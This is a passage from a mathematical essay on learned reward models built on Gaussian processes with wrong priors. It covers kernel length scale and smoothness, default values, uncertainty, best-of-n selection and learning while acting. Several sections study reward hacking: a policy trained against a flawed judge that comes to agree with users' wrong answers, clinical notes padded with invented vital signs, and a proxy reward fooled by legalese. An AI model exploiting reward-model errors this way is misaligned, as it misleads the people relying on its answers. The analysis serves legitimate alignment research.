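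### One wrong length scale in two places

Suppose the cases vary along a single line, such as the value of a stolen item, and the kernel is exponential, $k(x,x')=e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$. The true reward is a random draw with length scale $\ell=5$, but the learner assumes $\ell=1$. The default value is zero and the judgments are noiseless.

With this kernel, only the nearest judged case on each side affects a prediction. Midway between two judged cases a distance $g$ apart, their judgments have a combined weight of $1/\cosh(g/2\ell)$. At a distance $t$ beyond the last judged case, that case's judgment has a weight of $e^{-t/\ell}$. In both cases, the default value has the remaining weight.

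| New case | Weight on judgments, $\ell=5$ | Weight on judgments, $\ell=1$ | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between cases 0.1 apart | 0.99995 | 0.99875 | 0.014% |
| Midway between cases 1 apart | 0.995 | 0.887 | 11% |
| 1 unit beyond the last case | 0.82 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 5 units beyond the last case | 0.37 | 0.01 | 15% |

When a new case lies between two close neighbours, their judgments almost fix the prediction whatever the length scale, and their combined weight changes by only about 0.1%. One unit beyond the last case, the wrong length scale reduces the weight on that case's judgment from 0.82 to 0.37. If that case scored $-1$, the new one scores $-0.37$ when it should score $-0.82$. Five units out, the wrong length scale matters less, because even a learner with the right one can predict little there.

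Adding judgments between the existing ones soon makes the error between cases negligible. It does not reduce the error beyond the last case, because the prediction there depends only on that case.

The opposite mistake, assuming too long a length scale, can make predictions worse than ignoring the judgments, rather than just wasting information as too short a length scale does. If the true length scale is 1 and the learner assumes 5, the mean squared error one unit out again rises by 0.20, from 0.86 to 1.07. Ignoring the judgments and giving every new case the default value would produce an error of 1.

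### Priors that are too rough or too smooth

Smoothness is a more basic setting than length scale, because it limits how fast the error can fall as judgments accumulate. Wynne and colleagues prove bounds that express this in terms of where the judged cases lie. They use three measurements:

- The fill distance $h$ is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest judged case.
- The separation radius $q$ is half the smallest distance between two judged cases.
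- The mesh ratio $\rho=h/q$ measures how uneven the cases are.

Eleven cases placed every 0.1 from 0 to 1 have a fill distance and a separation radius of 0.05, so the mesh ratio is 1. Adding a twelfth case at 0.501, next to the one at 0.5, leaves the fill distance unchanged but raises the mesh ratio to 100.

Let $\tau_r$ be the number of derivatives that the true reward has and $\tau_k$ the number that functions built from the kernel have. (Both can be fractions.) For noiseless judgments, the root mean squared error over the region is at most

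$$C\,h^{\min(\tau_r,\tau_k)}\,\rho^{\max(\tau_k-\tau_r,\,0)}.$$

If the prior is too rough, $\tau_k$ limits the first exponent. Suppose the reward on a line has four derivatives and the cases are evenly spaced. Doubling the number of cases then divides the bound by 16 with a matching kernel, but by 4 with a kernel that has only two derivatives.

If the prior is too smooth, the first exponent is still $\tau_r$, the best that the true reward allows, but the bound now also grows with the mesh ratio. If the reward has two derivatives and the kernel has four, the near-duplicate at 0.501 multiplies the bound by 10,000. To see why, suppose two cases 0.001 apart have scores that differ by 0.01. Under a rough prior, this difference can be a local wiggle, but a very smooth prior leaves little room for one, so the learner extends a slope of 10 into the surrounding region.

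Length scale and amplitude (the kernel's overall variance) affect only the constant $C$, if they stay within fixed limits. The same is true of the prior mean, if it is at least as smooth as the true reward. The learner can even re-estimate these settings as judgments arrive. But the bound holds only inside the region the cases cover, and only once they cover it densely enough. It also does not apply to the squared-exponential kernel, which is infinitely smooth.

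Cases are rarely evenly spaced in practice, because raters judge whatever answers a language model happened to produce. Tuo and Wang (2020), in *Kriging Prediction with Isotropic Matérn Correlations*, analyzed random cases using the Matérn family of kernels, which has an adjustable smoothness and includes the exponential kernel. With random cases, the mesh ratio grows slightly faster than the number of cases. Among 100 random cases between 0 and 1, for example, the largest gap is typically about 0.05 and the smallest about 0.0001. The mesh ratio grows so quickly that the bound shrinks to zero only if the assumed smoothness is less than twice the true one.

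The paper's simulations support this result. With a true smoothness of 1.1 and an assumed smoothness of 2.8, doubling the number of cases on an even grid cut the largest error by about 53%. Doubling the number of random cases cut it by only about 11%, and the results were erratic enough that the error may never shrink to zero. When the true smoothness was 2.1 instead, doubling the number of random cases cut the error by about 65%.

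### What noise changes

Noise slows learning for every prior. On a line, if the reward has two derivatives and the cases are evenly spaced, halving the error takes 1.4 times as many judgments without noise and 5.7 times as many with it. For correctly specified Gaussian noise, the bound that Wynne and colleagues prove is best when the kernel has $d/2$ more derivatives than the true reward, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, because random draws from a Gaussian process have about $d/2$ fewer derivatives than the functions built from its kernel.

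Wang and Jing study noisy judgments when the true reward is a random draw. If the cases are evenly spread and the learner sets its assumed noise suitably, a kernel that is too smooth still achieves the best possible convergence rate. The guaranteed rate is slower if the kernel is too rough.

This seems to contradict Sollich's result that a student whose weights fall much too fast needs about 100 times as many judgments to halve its error, instead of 2.5 times as many. But Sollich's student kept its assumed noise fixed. Under Wang and Jing's rates, the same student would also need only 2.5 times as many if it lowered its assumed noise variance in proportion to $n^{-4}$, where $n$ is the number of judgments, because it could then pick up fine patterns despite their tiny weights. A prior that is too smooth is therefore much less harmful if the developer retunes the assumed noise as data come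 in.

Wang and Jing also find that when the true reward is a fixed function instead of a random draw, kernel ridge regression with a suitable penalty keeps the best rate even if the kernel is rougher than the reward, as long as it is at least half as smooth.

Some raters misread the instructions, and others click at random. Wynne and colleagues cover such errors with a bound that allows any kind of corruption. If the cases are evenly spaced and the assumed noise has a standard deviation proportional to $h^{\tau_k-d/2}$, the error is at most a constant times

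$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}\;+\;n^{-\min(\tau_r,\tau_k)/d},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the corruption in judgment $i$ (for random corruption, the bound uses an average). The first term is the typical size of the corruption over all judgments, and the second is the error without corruption.

If 100 judgments are each off by 1, the first term is 0.1 when there are 10,000 judgments and 0.01 when there are a million. If 1% of judgments are off by 1, the term stays at 0.1 however many judgments there are. Wang and Jing point out that when every judgment has ordinary noise, this bound never reaches zero, because it allows for any corruption. They get a bound that does reach zero by assuming that the noise is independent and has no heavy tails.

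Assuming the scores have no noise when they do makes unevenly spaced cases more dangerous. Even if the smoothness is right, Wynne and colleagues' bound for this situation multiplies the noise by a power of the mesh ratio, which measures how uneven the spacing is. Near-duplicate cases with conflicting scores are an example.

### Errors that vanish as cases fill a region

The bounds so far concern how fast the error falls. The statistician Michael Stein proved the stronger result that a learner with the wrong prior can eventually do as well as one with the right prior. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Asymptotically Optimal Linear Prediction of Random Fields* (Kirchner and Bolin, 2020) describes the setting, in which noiseless cases fill a fixed region and the learner uses the wrong mean and kernel. The ratio of the learner's mean squared error to the best possible one approaches 1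 if the wrong and right priors are equivalent, meaning that they assign zero probability to the same events.

The result doesn't require the two priors to be equivalent. Doubling a kernel's amplitude, for example, gives a prior that isn't equivalent to the original but makes the same noiseless predictions. Kirchner and Bolin therefore replace equivalence with conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for the ratio to approach 1 for all predictions at once. When two kernels have the same eigenfunctions, the condition on the kernels is that the ratio of the weights they give each pattern approaches a positive constant as the patterns get finer. Errors in the weights of broad patterns stop mattering once there are enough judgments to determine those patterns.

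In the length-scale example, the weight of a wave with frequency $\omega$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1/\ell}{1/\ell^2+\omega^2}.$$

At high frequencies, the ratio of the assumed weight to the true one approaches 5, so the condition holds. The wrong length scale raises the error midway between cases by 11% at a spacing of 1, by 0.014% at a spacing of 0.1, and by practically nothing at smaller spacings. The factor of 5 affects only the learner's uncertainty, making its stated variance between cases about five times the actual mean squared error.

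Matérn kernels in general must have the right smoothness to match the best learner's error for every prediction, but their amplitude and length scale can take any positive values. With the wrong smoothness, the ratio of the weights goes to zero or infinity, though the error can still fall at the best rate, as Tuo and Wang found for evenly spaced cases and a kernel that is too smooth.

*Equivalence of measures and asymptotically optimal linear prediction for Gaussian random fields* (Bolin and Kirchner, 2021) extends the result to kernels whose length scale varies from place to place. Getting this variation wrong is also mostly harmless, subject to conditions at the edge of the region. However, the relative length scales in different directions must be right. If a reward model's prior treats rewards as changing equally fast with tone and honesty, when they really change much faster with honesty,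 we can't expect the effect of that error to vanish completely.

### Why judgments may not reveal the length scale

A developer can't always estimate the length scale from judgments about cases in a fixed region. *Asymptotic analysis of covariance parameter estimation for Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2018) summarizes earlier results showing that no method can reliably estimate some kernel settings, however many cases fill the region. The effect of these settings on predictions there also shrinks to zero as the cases fill the region.

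On a line, the exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and length scale 5 is hard to distinguish from the one with amplitude 0.2 and length scale 1, because both have the same ratio of amplitude to length scale, 0.2, and this ratio determines how much nearby rewards differ. For two cases 0.1 apart, the expected squared difference in reward is 0.0396 under the first kernel and 0.0381 under the second, a gap of 4%. For cases 0.01 apart, the gap is 0.4%. Adding cases to the same interval therefore gives more pairs, but they are closer together and help less in identifying the right kernel. One unit beyond the interval, the kernels give the nearest judgment weights of 0.82 and 0.37 respectively.

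Predictions inside the region barely depend on the length scale, so a wrong value does little harm there. For the same reason, successes and failures inside the region carry almost no information about the length scale. Predictions outside the region do depend on it, but the learner has no data there.

Bolin and Kirchner show that this depends on the number of dimensions. For Matérn kernels with the same smoothness, data from a fixed region can't determine both amplitude and length scale in up to three dimensions. In four or more, a difference in either makes the priors distinguishable in principle. The threshold can be explained roughly by counting patterns at each frequency. Two priors are distinguishable if the squared relative differences between their weights have an infinite sum. Once the amplitudes are matched as above, the relative difference at frequency $\omega$ shrinks as $\omega^{-2}$,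 so its square shrinks as $\omega^{-4}$. The number of patterns near frequency $\omega$ grows as $\omega^{d-1}$. The sum therefore behaves like that of $\omega^{d-5}$, which is finite for $d\le3$ and infinite for $d\ge4$. An embedding has far more than four dimensions, but the result also requires the judged cases to fill the region, which is infeasible in so many dimensions.

Spreading the cases out makes the kernel's settings easier to estimate. Bachoc explains that when the region grows with the number of cases, every identifiable setting strongly affects predictions and can be estimated. Distant cases are nearly independent, so each new area adds evidence about the kernel. For a reward model, this favours collecting judgments about new kinds of situation over adding more of the same kind.

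Bachoc also compares two ways of choosing a kernel's settings when no setting is exactly right. Maximum likelihood picks the settings that make the judgments most probable. Cross-validation picks the settings that best predict each judgment from the others. When the cases are drawn at random from a growing region, cross-validation ends up with the lowest average squared error on new cases from that region. Maximum likelihood minimizes a different measure of fit and can predict worse.

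Cross-validation is still a weak guide to what happens beyond the judged cases. If the cases in the length-scale example are 0.1 apart, leaving them out one at a time produces errors only about 0.1% larger with length scale 1 than with length scale 5. A developer would need a very large sample to detect this. Leaving out a whole stretch at the edge would be more informative, since the difference one unit from the remaining cases is 62%.

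### The default value

The default value has the least effect where the judgments are dense. With a length scale of 1, a default that is wrong by 1 moves the score by about 0.001 midway between two cases 0.1 apart. It moves the score by 0.63 one unit beyond the last case, and by 0.95 three units beyond. With a length scale of 5, the errors at those two distances beyond the last case would be 0.18 and 0.45. A length scale that is too short increases the harm from a bad default.

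Kirchner and Bolin give a condition under which the effect of a wrong default vanishes as judged cases fill a region. The difference between the true and assumed means must be a function that the kernel can express with finite complexity. For the exponential kernel on an interval, a constant error or a steady slope satisfies this, but a jump does not. Suppose the true mean rises by 1 at the point where the owner gives consent, and the learner's default is flat. Midway between two judged cases on either side of the jump, the learner's average prediction is off by 0.5. With length scale 5, its mean squared error there is about 26 times the best possible if the cases are 0.1 apart, and about 250 times if they are 0.01 apart. More judgments confine the problem to a narrower gap, but inside that gap the learner's error grows relative to that of a learner that knows where the boundary is.

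A default value of zero assumes that actions far from the judged cases are neutral. Suppose the judged thefts are ordered by severity, and the worst of them scores $-1$. With a length scale of 1, a theft one unit worse scores $-0.37$, two units worse $-0.14$ and three units worse $-0.05$, so worse thefts rank higher. A robot that had to choose among these thefts would pick the worst one, and a stronger search would find even worse ones.

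Returning to the default value can also stop an optimizer from exploiting a trend. If longer answers scored better in training, a linear kernel extends that trend to answers of 10,000 words. With an exponential kernel, the score falls back towards zero once an answer is much longer than any that were judged, so an optimizer gains nothing by padding further. Which kernel errs more depends on whether the trend continues beyond the judged cases.

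**A pessimistic default.** With a default of $-2$, the robot would no longer prefer poisoning a well, which scored 0 earlier, to stealing candy, which scored $-1$. But calling an ambulance would also score $-2$ if nothing like it had been judged, so the robot would steal candy rather than call an ambulance.

The robot takes an unfamiliar action whenever every familiar one scores below the default. If a good familiar option is always available, defaults of zero and $-2$ lead to the same choices. In an emergency where every familiar option scores $-0.5$, the robot tries something unfamiliar with a default of zero, but chooses a familiar option if the default is $-2$. A pessimistic default suits a robot that can safely do nothing, but not one that faces situations in which the familiar responses are all bad.

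This threshold is less useful to a developer when the reward model is trained only on comparisons. Suppose a model has a constant default and is trained only on the fact that raters prefer answer A to answer B. If both answers have the same prior variance, training raises A's score above the default and lowers B's by the same amount. An answer unlike either of them keeps the default score, so it ranks between them whatever the default is. To make the model pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, the developer needs ratings on an absolute scale, comparisons that include some unfamiliar answers, or a default that varies from answer to answer.

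**A pretrained mean** is a default score that comes from another model, such as one trained on a large body of text, so it can vary between actions. Poisoning a well could then start with a very low score, and calling an ambulance with a high one, before anyone has judged either. Of the three options, only this one can distinguish between unfamiliar actions.

A pretrained mean also has errors that an optimizer can exploit, much as it can exploit errors in cross similarities. Under a constant default, 100 equally good unfamiliar actions get the same score. If the pretrained mean has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scoring action is overrated by about 1.25 on average. Judgments correct these errors only near the judged cases, so an optimizer that can move away from those cases will tend to find places where the pretrained mean is too high and no judgment is close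 enough to lower it.

### Where the picture of distance breaks down

When cases lie on a line, it is obvious which ones fall between judged cases and which fall beyond them. This distinction applies only partly in a reward model's embedding, which can have thousands of dimensions.

Filling a region becomes much harder. With evenly spread cases, halving the distance to the nearest judged case takes $2^d$ times as many. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, calculated what this does to the error when the student's kernel differs from the teacher's, which generates the true reward. They assumed noiseless cases on a regular grid that wraps around at the edges. Let the weights of fine waves fall as $\omega^{-\alpha_T}$ for the teacher's kernel and $\omega^{-\alpha_S}$ for the student's. The mean squared error then falls as $n^{-\beta}$, with

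$$\beta=\frac{\min(\alpha_T-d,\;2\alpha_S)}{d}.$$

The error of a student that is too smooth falls with the same exponent as that of a student with the right kernel. If the student is too rough, its error falls more slowly only when $2\alpha_S$ is less than $\alpha_T-d$. The bound from Wynne and colleagues is weaker than this result. For a very smooth reward on a line and an exponential kernel, it guarantees only that the root mean squared error falls as $n^{-1}$, while on the grid the error falls as $n^{-2}$.

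The number of dimensions matters far more than the mismatch. If both kernels are exponential, $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_S$ both equal $d+1$, and $\beta$ is $1/d$. Halving the mean squared error then takes twice as many judgments in one dimension, 1,024 times as many in ten, and about $10^{30}$ times as many in a hundred. In simulations with random cases on a sphere, the exponents approached the same formula as the sample size grew.

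The problem is less severe with real data, which effectively have fewer dimensions than input values. Spigler and colleagues measured how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as a dataset grows. By this measure, the MNIST images of digits, which have 784 pixels, behave as if they had about 15 dimensions, and the CIFAR10 photographs, which have 3,072 input values, behave as if they had about 35. Even so, halving the distance between neighbours would take about 33,000 times as many digits or 34 billion times as many photographs.

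The error on these images fell much faster than the distances did. The exponent was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR10, so halving the squared error took about 6 and 1,000 times as many images, respectively. An exponential and a squared-exponential kernel gave nearly the same exponents, although they differ greatly in smoothness. Spigler and colleagues predicted the exponents fairly well from how much of the target lay in patterns beyond the $n$ heaviest. For these datasets, task-model alignment is a better guide to the error than the distance to the nearest judged case.

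Distances in many dimensions can also become too alike to be useful. If cases have 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, and the length scale of a squared-exponential kernel gives a typical pair a similarity of 0.5, about 80% of pairs have a similarity between 0.48 and 0.52. Hardly any case is close to another or clearly out of range. Features in a real embedding are correlated, so the effect is weaker, but a length scale that looks sensible for average distances may still separate cases poorly.

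The most serious weakness is that distance in an embedding may not match the differences people care about. A pessimistic default protects against an unfamiliar action only if the kernel places that action far from the ones raters have judged. Poisoning a well could be described as adding something to the village's water, which is close to the wording of a harmless action that raters approved. If the embedding places the two together, the new action gets the approved action's score instead of the default value.

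## Noise, uncertainty and optimization of the learned reward

An embedding that places poisoning a well next to a harmless action also makes the reward model's uncertainty about its score too low. Suppose raters gave the harmless action $+1$, and the kernel gives the two actions a similarity of 0.95. Without noise, the model predicts 0.95 for poisoning the well, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Taken literally, this prediction implies about a 0.1% chance that the action is bad.

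### Stated uncertainty under a wrong kernel

The variance of a Gaussian process's prediction depends on the kernel, the assumed noise and where the cases lie, but not on the judgments themselves. With fixed settings, a new judgment therefore lowers the uncertainty around its case by the same amount whether it agrees with the model's prediction or contradicts it. (This is exact for numerical judgments with Gaussian noise. When the model learns from comparisons, the outcomes have some effect.)

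A wrong kernel can therefore make the model confidently wrong. In the stolen-car example, swapping the car theft's similarities to the two judged actions changes the theft's score from $-0.875$ to $+0.875$. The standard deviation stays at 0.6, so the model assigns a 93% probability that stealing a car has a positive reward.

A length scale that is too long has a similar effect. When the learner in the earlier example assumed a length scale of 5 instead of 1, its mean squared error one unit beyond the last judged case was 1.07, but it predicted a variance of only 0.33. As a result, its 95% interval contained the true reward only 72% of the time.

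### Fitting the variance to the judgments

The judgments can affect the uncertainty if the developer uses them to set the kernel's overall variance, $\sigma^2$. Without noise, this only multiplies every stated variance by the same factor. *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2013) compares maximum likelihood and cross-validation for choosing $\sigma^2$ when the rest of the kernel may be wrong. Assume the prior mean is zero, and let $K$ hold the training similarities for a variance of 1 and $y$ the $n$ judgments.

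- Maximum likelihood sets the variance to $y^\top K^{-1}y/n$.
- Cross-validation sets it to the average squared prediction error, after dividing each squared error by the variance that $K$ implies for that prediction.

Suppose candy theft has a reward of $-1$, the returned wallet has a reward of $+1$, and their similarity is 0.2. Maximum likelihood gives a prior variance of 1.25. Cross-validation predicts $+0.2$ for the candy theft from the wallet alone, an error of 1.2. With a prior variance of 1, the variance of this prediction is 0.96, so the ratio of squared error to variance is $1.44/0.96=1.5$. The wallet gives the same ratio, so cross-validation sets the prior variance to 1.5.

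Maximum likelihood is better than cross-validation if the rest of the kernel is right. Both estimates are then correct on average, but the maximum likelihood estimate has the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. When the kernel is wrong, cross-validation usually gives more accurate uncertainties. Bachoc simulated 70 cases in five dimensions and gave the learner the wrong smoothness or length scale. As this error grew, the bias in the stated variances grew faster under maximum likelihood than under cross-validation. Adding cases didn't remove the bias under either method, but the bias levelled off at a lower value under cross-validation.

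Bachoc also tested both methods on a known smooth function of three inputs, with 100 cases. With an exponential kernel, which is too rough for this function, the stated variances were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6 under maximum likelihood and 1.2 under cross-validation. With the most suitable kernel, the factor was about 1.3 for both. But on a function of ten inputs, when cross-validation also had to choose ten length scales for a squared-exponential kernel, its variances were wrong by a factor of almost 5, compared with about 2 for maximum likelihood.

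Cross-validation also did worse when the judged cases formed a regular grid. It chose a variance that suited predictions at the grid points but, when the kernel was wrong, didn't suit predictions between them. A developer who calibrates a reward model's uncertainty on held-out cases runs a similar risk when those cases relate to the other judged cases differently than new situations do.

Neither method can correct the relative uncertainty of different cases, because a single factor rescales all the variances. If the model's variance is too low for poisoning wells and too high for stealing candy, no choice of $\sigma^2$ fixes both.

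### Choosing the highest score

Errors in noise and uncertainty become more important when a system searches for the option with the highest score. Let $m_i$ be the posterior mean of option $i$, and let $i^*$ be the option for which it is highest. If the prior and the assumed noise are correct, then

$$E[r_{i^*}\mid\text{data}]=m_{i^*}.$$

The data already determine which option is $i^*$, so choosing it provides no further information about its reward. On average, the chosen option is therefore as good as the model predicts, however many options there are, though an individual choice can still disappoint. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this identity in a proof.

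Suppose 100 options have independent true rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and each gets one rating with a noise variance of 1. The highest rating averages 3.5. A correct model halves every rating, because half of the variance in the ratings is noise. Its prediction for the top option therefore averages 1.8, which matches that option's average true reward. The next table shows the results when the model has the wrong prior or noise.

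| Situation | Predicted reward of the chosen option | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and noise correct | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Model assumes a prior variance of 9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 further options with noise variance 9; model assumes 1 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| As above, but the further options have a true mean of $-1$ | 3.5 | $-0.2$ |

In the second row, the model multiplies every rating by 0.9 instead of 0.5. Its predictions are too extreme, but their order is unchanged, so it chooses the same option and loses nothing. The error matters if the model must compare the top option with something of known value. It would reject a certain reward of 2.5 for an option that it scores at 3.2 but that delivers 1.8.

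The third row adds unfamiliar options that are no better or worse on average. Their ratings are noisier, with a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 1.4, so they get nearly all the highest ratings. The model should multiply these ratings by 0.1 to account for the noise, but it multiplies them by 0.5 like the rest. Adding these options therefore cuts the reward from 1.8 to 0.8. A model that used the correct multiplier would still choose mostly familiar options and get at least 1.8.

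In the last row, the model also has the wrong default value for the unfamiliar options. It still prefers them, and the result is worse than choosing a familiar option at random.

Tests on randomly chosen familiar options would not reveal the problem in the last two rows. Rating the chosen option again would, because in the third row the model predicted 4.0 for that option, but new ratings of it average 0.8.

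### Low average error and large losses

The loss from a search also depends on whether the reward model's errors are spread out or concentrated in a few answers. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) discusses best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model scores the selected answer at least as high as a fresh random answer with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 99% for $n=100$. But the selected answer's true reward can fall short of the best achievable by an amount that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2n}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers.

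A rare error produces this growth. Suppose the model overrates 1% of answers by 1 and scores the rest correctly, so its mean squared error is 0.01. A sample of 100 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer. With the same mean squared error, a model that overrates only one answer in 10,000 can overrate it by 10, and a best-of-10,000 sample will usually include such an answer. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the overrating of the selected answer grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

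Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound for training against a learned reward. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ measures the optimization pressure. Let $h$ be the true reward and $\rho$ the distribution of answers on which experts check the learned reward. The loss, compared with training on the true reward, is at most

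$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times C\times\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r).$$

The variance measures the error on the checked answers. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between how often a trained model gives an answer and how often that answer appears in $\rho$, across models trained on $r$, on $h$ or on any mixture of the two. A low error on checked answers guarantees little if training makes some rarely checked answers common.

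For example, suppose 99% of a model's answers are good, with a true reward of 0. The other 1% are bad, with a true reward of $-1$, but the learned reward gives them $+1$. The learned reward's mean squared error is 0.04, but training with $\beta=10$ raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 99.6%. If the experts checked ordinary answers, the coverage factor is about 100 and the bound is about 20. The bound is loose, because the actual loss is 1.45, including a penalty for moving away from the original model.

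To find such errors, Dandapanthula and colleagues use a method they call envelope sampling to choose which answers to check. For each answer, they take the highest probability that training could give it under any reward within a set distance of the current one. Then they sample answers in proportion to these probabilities.

They tested this on trivia questions where the user voiced belief in a wrong answer. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and training against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. When they corrected the judge using 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate after training was still above 33%. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. The setting was artificial because the model could only choose between the correct answer and the user's, and they had told the judge to reward agreement.

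In a more realistic test, a language model wrote clinical notes and another model scored them for completeness. The scoring model overrated notes with invented vital signs, though such notes were rare before training. The team revised the scoring criteria using eight labelled notes and then trained the writer. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% with ordinary labelled notes, but fell to 1.0% with envelope notes. The reference labels came from a language model, not from physicians.

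Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a much more capable optimizer. They compare an agent that acts at random with one that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary reward. The random agent mostly leaves the world as it was, while the second can produce extreme outcomes that look nothing like the present world. Avoiding catastrophe then requires a reward function with a great deal of information about what people want, and a yes-or-no judgment supplies at most one bit. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and can still produce valuable outcomes. The argument assumes that optimizing an arbitrary reward usually ends far worse than the status quo. It also assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover developers who correct the reward as errors appear.

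### Measurements of over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a system keeps gaining learned reward while its true reward stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues summarize a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold reward first rose with the square root of $K$ and then declined, where $K$ measures how far the optimized model's answers had moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ selection, $K$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 at $n=100$.

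Aouad and colleagues ask how the number of comparisons, $M$, changes this. If gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Since the rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other answer. The most that a search can gain is therefore the advantage of the best of $2pM$ draws over an average one, which grows very slowly with $M$.

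This theory ignores similarity between answers, so its close fit to reward models that do generalize is surprising. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on $M$ comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but tests on larger reward models favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. That quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so more data help, but each further gain takes far more comparisons than the last.

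Optimizing a proxy reward may not raise the true reward at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run for legal reasoning with a proxy reward that favoured surface features such as citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from $-0.5$ to $+1.7$, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The researchers built this bias into the proxy deliberately, so the run shows what a shortcut can do but not how often reward models learn one.

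Changing the training method doesn't remove over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimization and selection among sampled answers.

### Learning while acting with a wrong prior

An agent that gets feedback on its own choices can discover its errors. Thompson sampling is a common method for such agents. At each step, the agent draws a reward function from its posterior, takes the best action under that function, observes the reward and updates the posterior.

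Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove that using a wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

$$2H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}\cdot B.$$

- $H$ is the horizon, the number of decisions the agent makes.
- $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.
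- $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions.

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to deviate. Averaged over the histories that arise under the correct prior, the two posteriors differ by at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ at each step, and so do the action probabilities. Over $H$ steps, the chance that the two agents act differently at some point is at most $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. The other factor of $H$ arises because an agent that deviates can lose up to $B$ on each of $H$ decisions.

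With $\mathrm{TV}=0.001$ and $B=1$, the bound is 0.2 for 10 decisions and 20 for 100. At 500 decisions it reaches 500, the most the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so any general bound must grow with the square of the number of decisions.

For many priors, though, the bound greatly overstates the harm. Doubling the amplitude of an exponential kernel on an interval produces a prior whose total variation distance from the original is 1, the maximum. Without noise, however, the doubling changes only how much the agent explores.

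In one simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, agents made ten decisions, choosing each time from six actions that fell into two groups with correlated rewards. One agent learned the average reward of each action from earlier tasks but assumed the actions were unrelated. It levelled off at a much lower reward than an agent that also learned the correlations. With enough earlier tasks, the agent that learned the correlations nearly matched one given the correct prior. The correlations therefore mattered even though the agents received feedback on every choice.

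A developer usually can't measure the total variation distance, because the correct prior is unknown. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the prediction loss of a model trained to predict each outcome from the previous ones. The model is used to simulate the outcomes the agent hasn't seen, and the paper proves that its prediction loss on existing data limits how much reward the agent loses. The model must predict sequences of outcomes well, not just the next one. A fair coin and a coin with two identical but unknown faces both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but that toss reveals all later tosses only for the second coin. A low loss on existing data also doesn't guarantee a low loss in new situations.

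Given enough time, an agent can recover from a wrong prior if that prior gives the truth some probability. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze Thompson sampling when none of the agent's models is true. They find three possible outcomes when there are two actions and two models that recommend different actions. The table uses invented rewards to illustrate two of these outcomes.

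| | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 |
| Self-confirming: model A | 1 | 0 |
| Self-confirming: model B | 0 | 2 |
| Self-defeating: model A | 3 | 2 |
| Self-defeating: model B | 1 | 4 |

In the self-confirming case, each action produces evidence for the model that recommends it. Model A recommends action 1, and model B recommends action 2. The agent eventually settles on one model, depending on chance and the prior. If it settles on A, it loses 1 on every decision from then on, because it stops trying action 2 and never finds out that A underrates it.

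In the self-defeating case, each model overrates the action it recommends, so taking that action produces evidence for the other model. The agent keeps switching between the two models forever. In this example, it takes each action about half the time and loses an average of 0.5 per decision.

The third outcome occurs when one model is closer to the truth for both actions. The agent then converges on that model and does well only if the model recommends the better action.

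An agent that overrates an action tries it and collects evidence against it, but it may never try an underrated action enough to correct the error. Training against a fixed reward model is instead vulnerable to overrated answers, because no new judgments correct them and the training keeps making them more common.

### Errors in the model of human feedback

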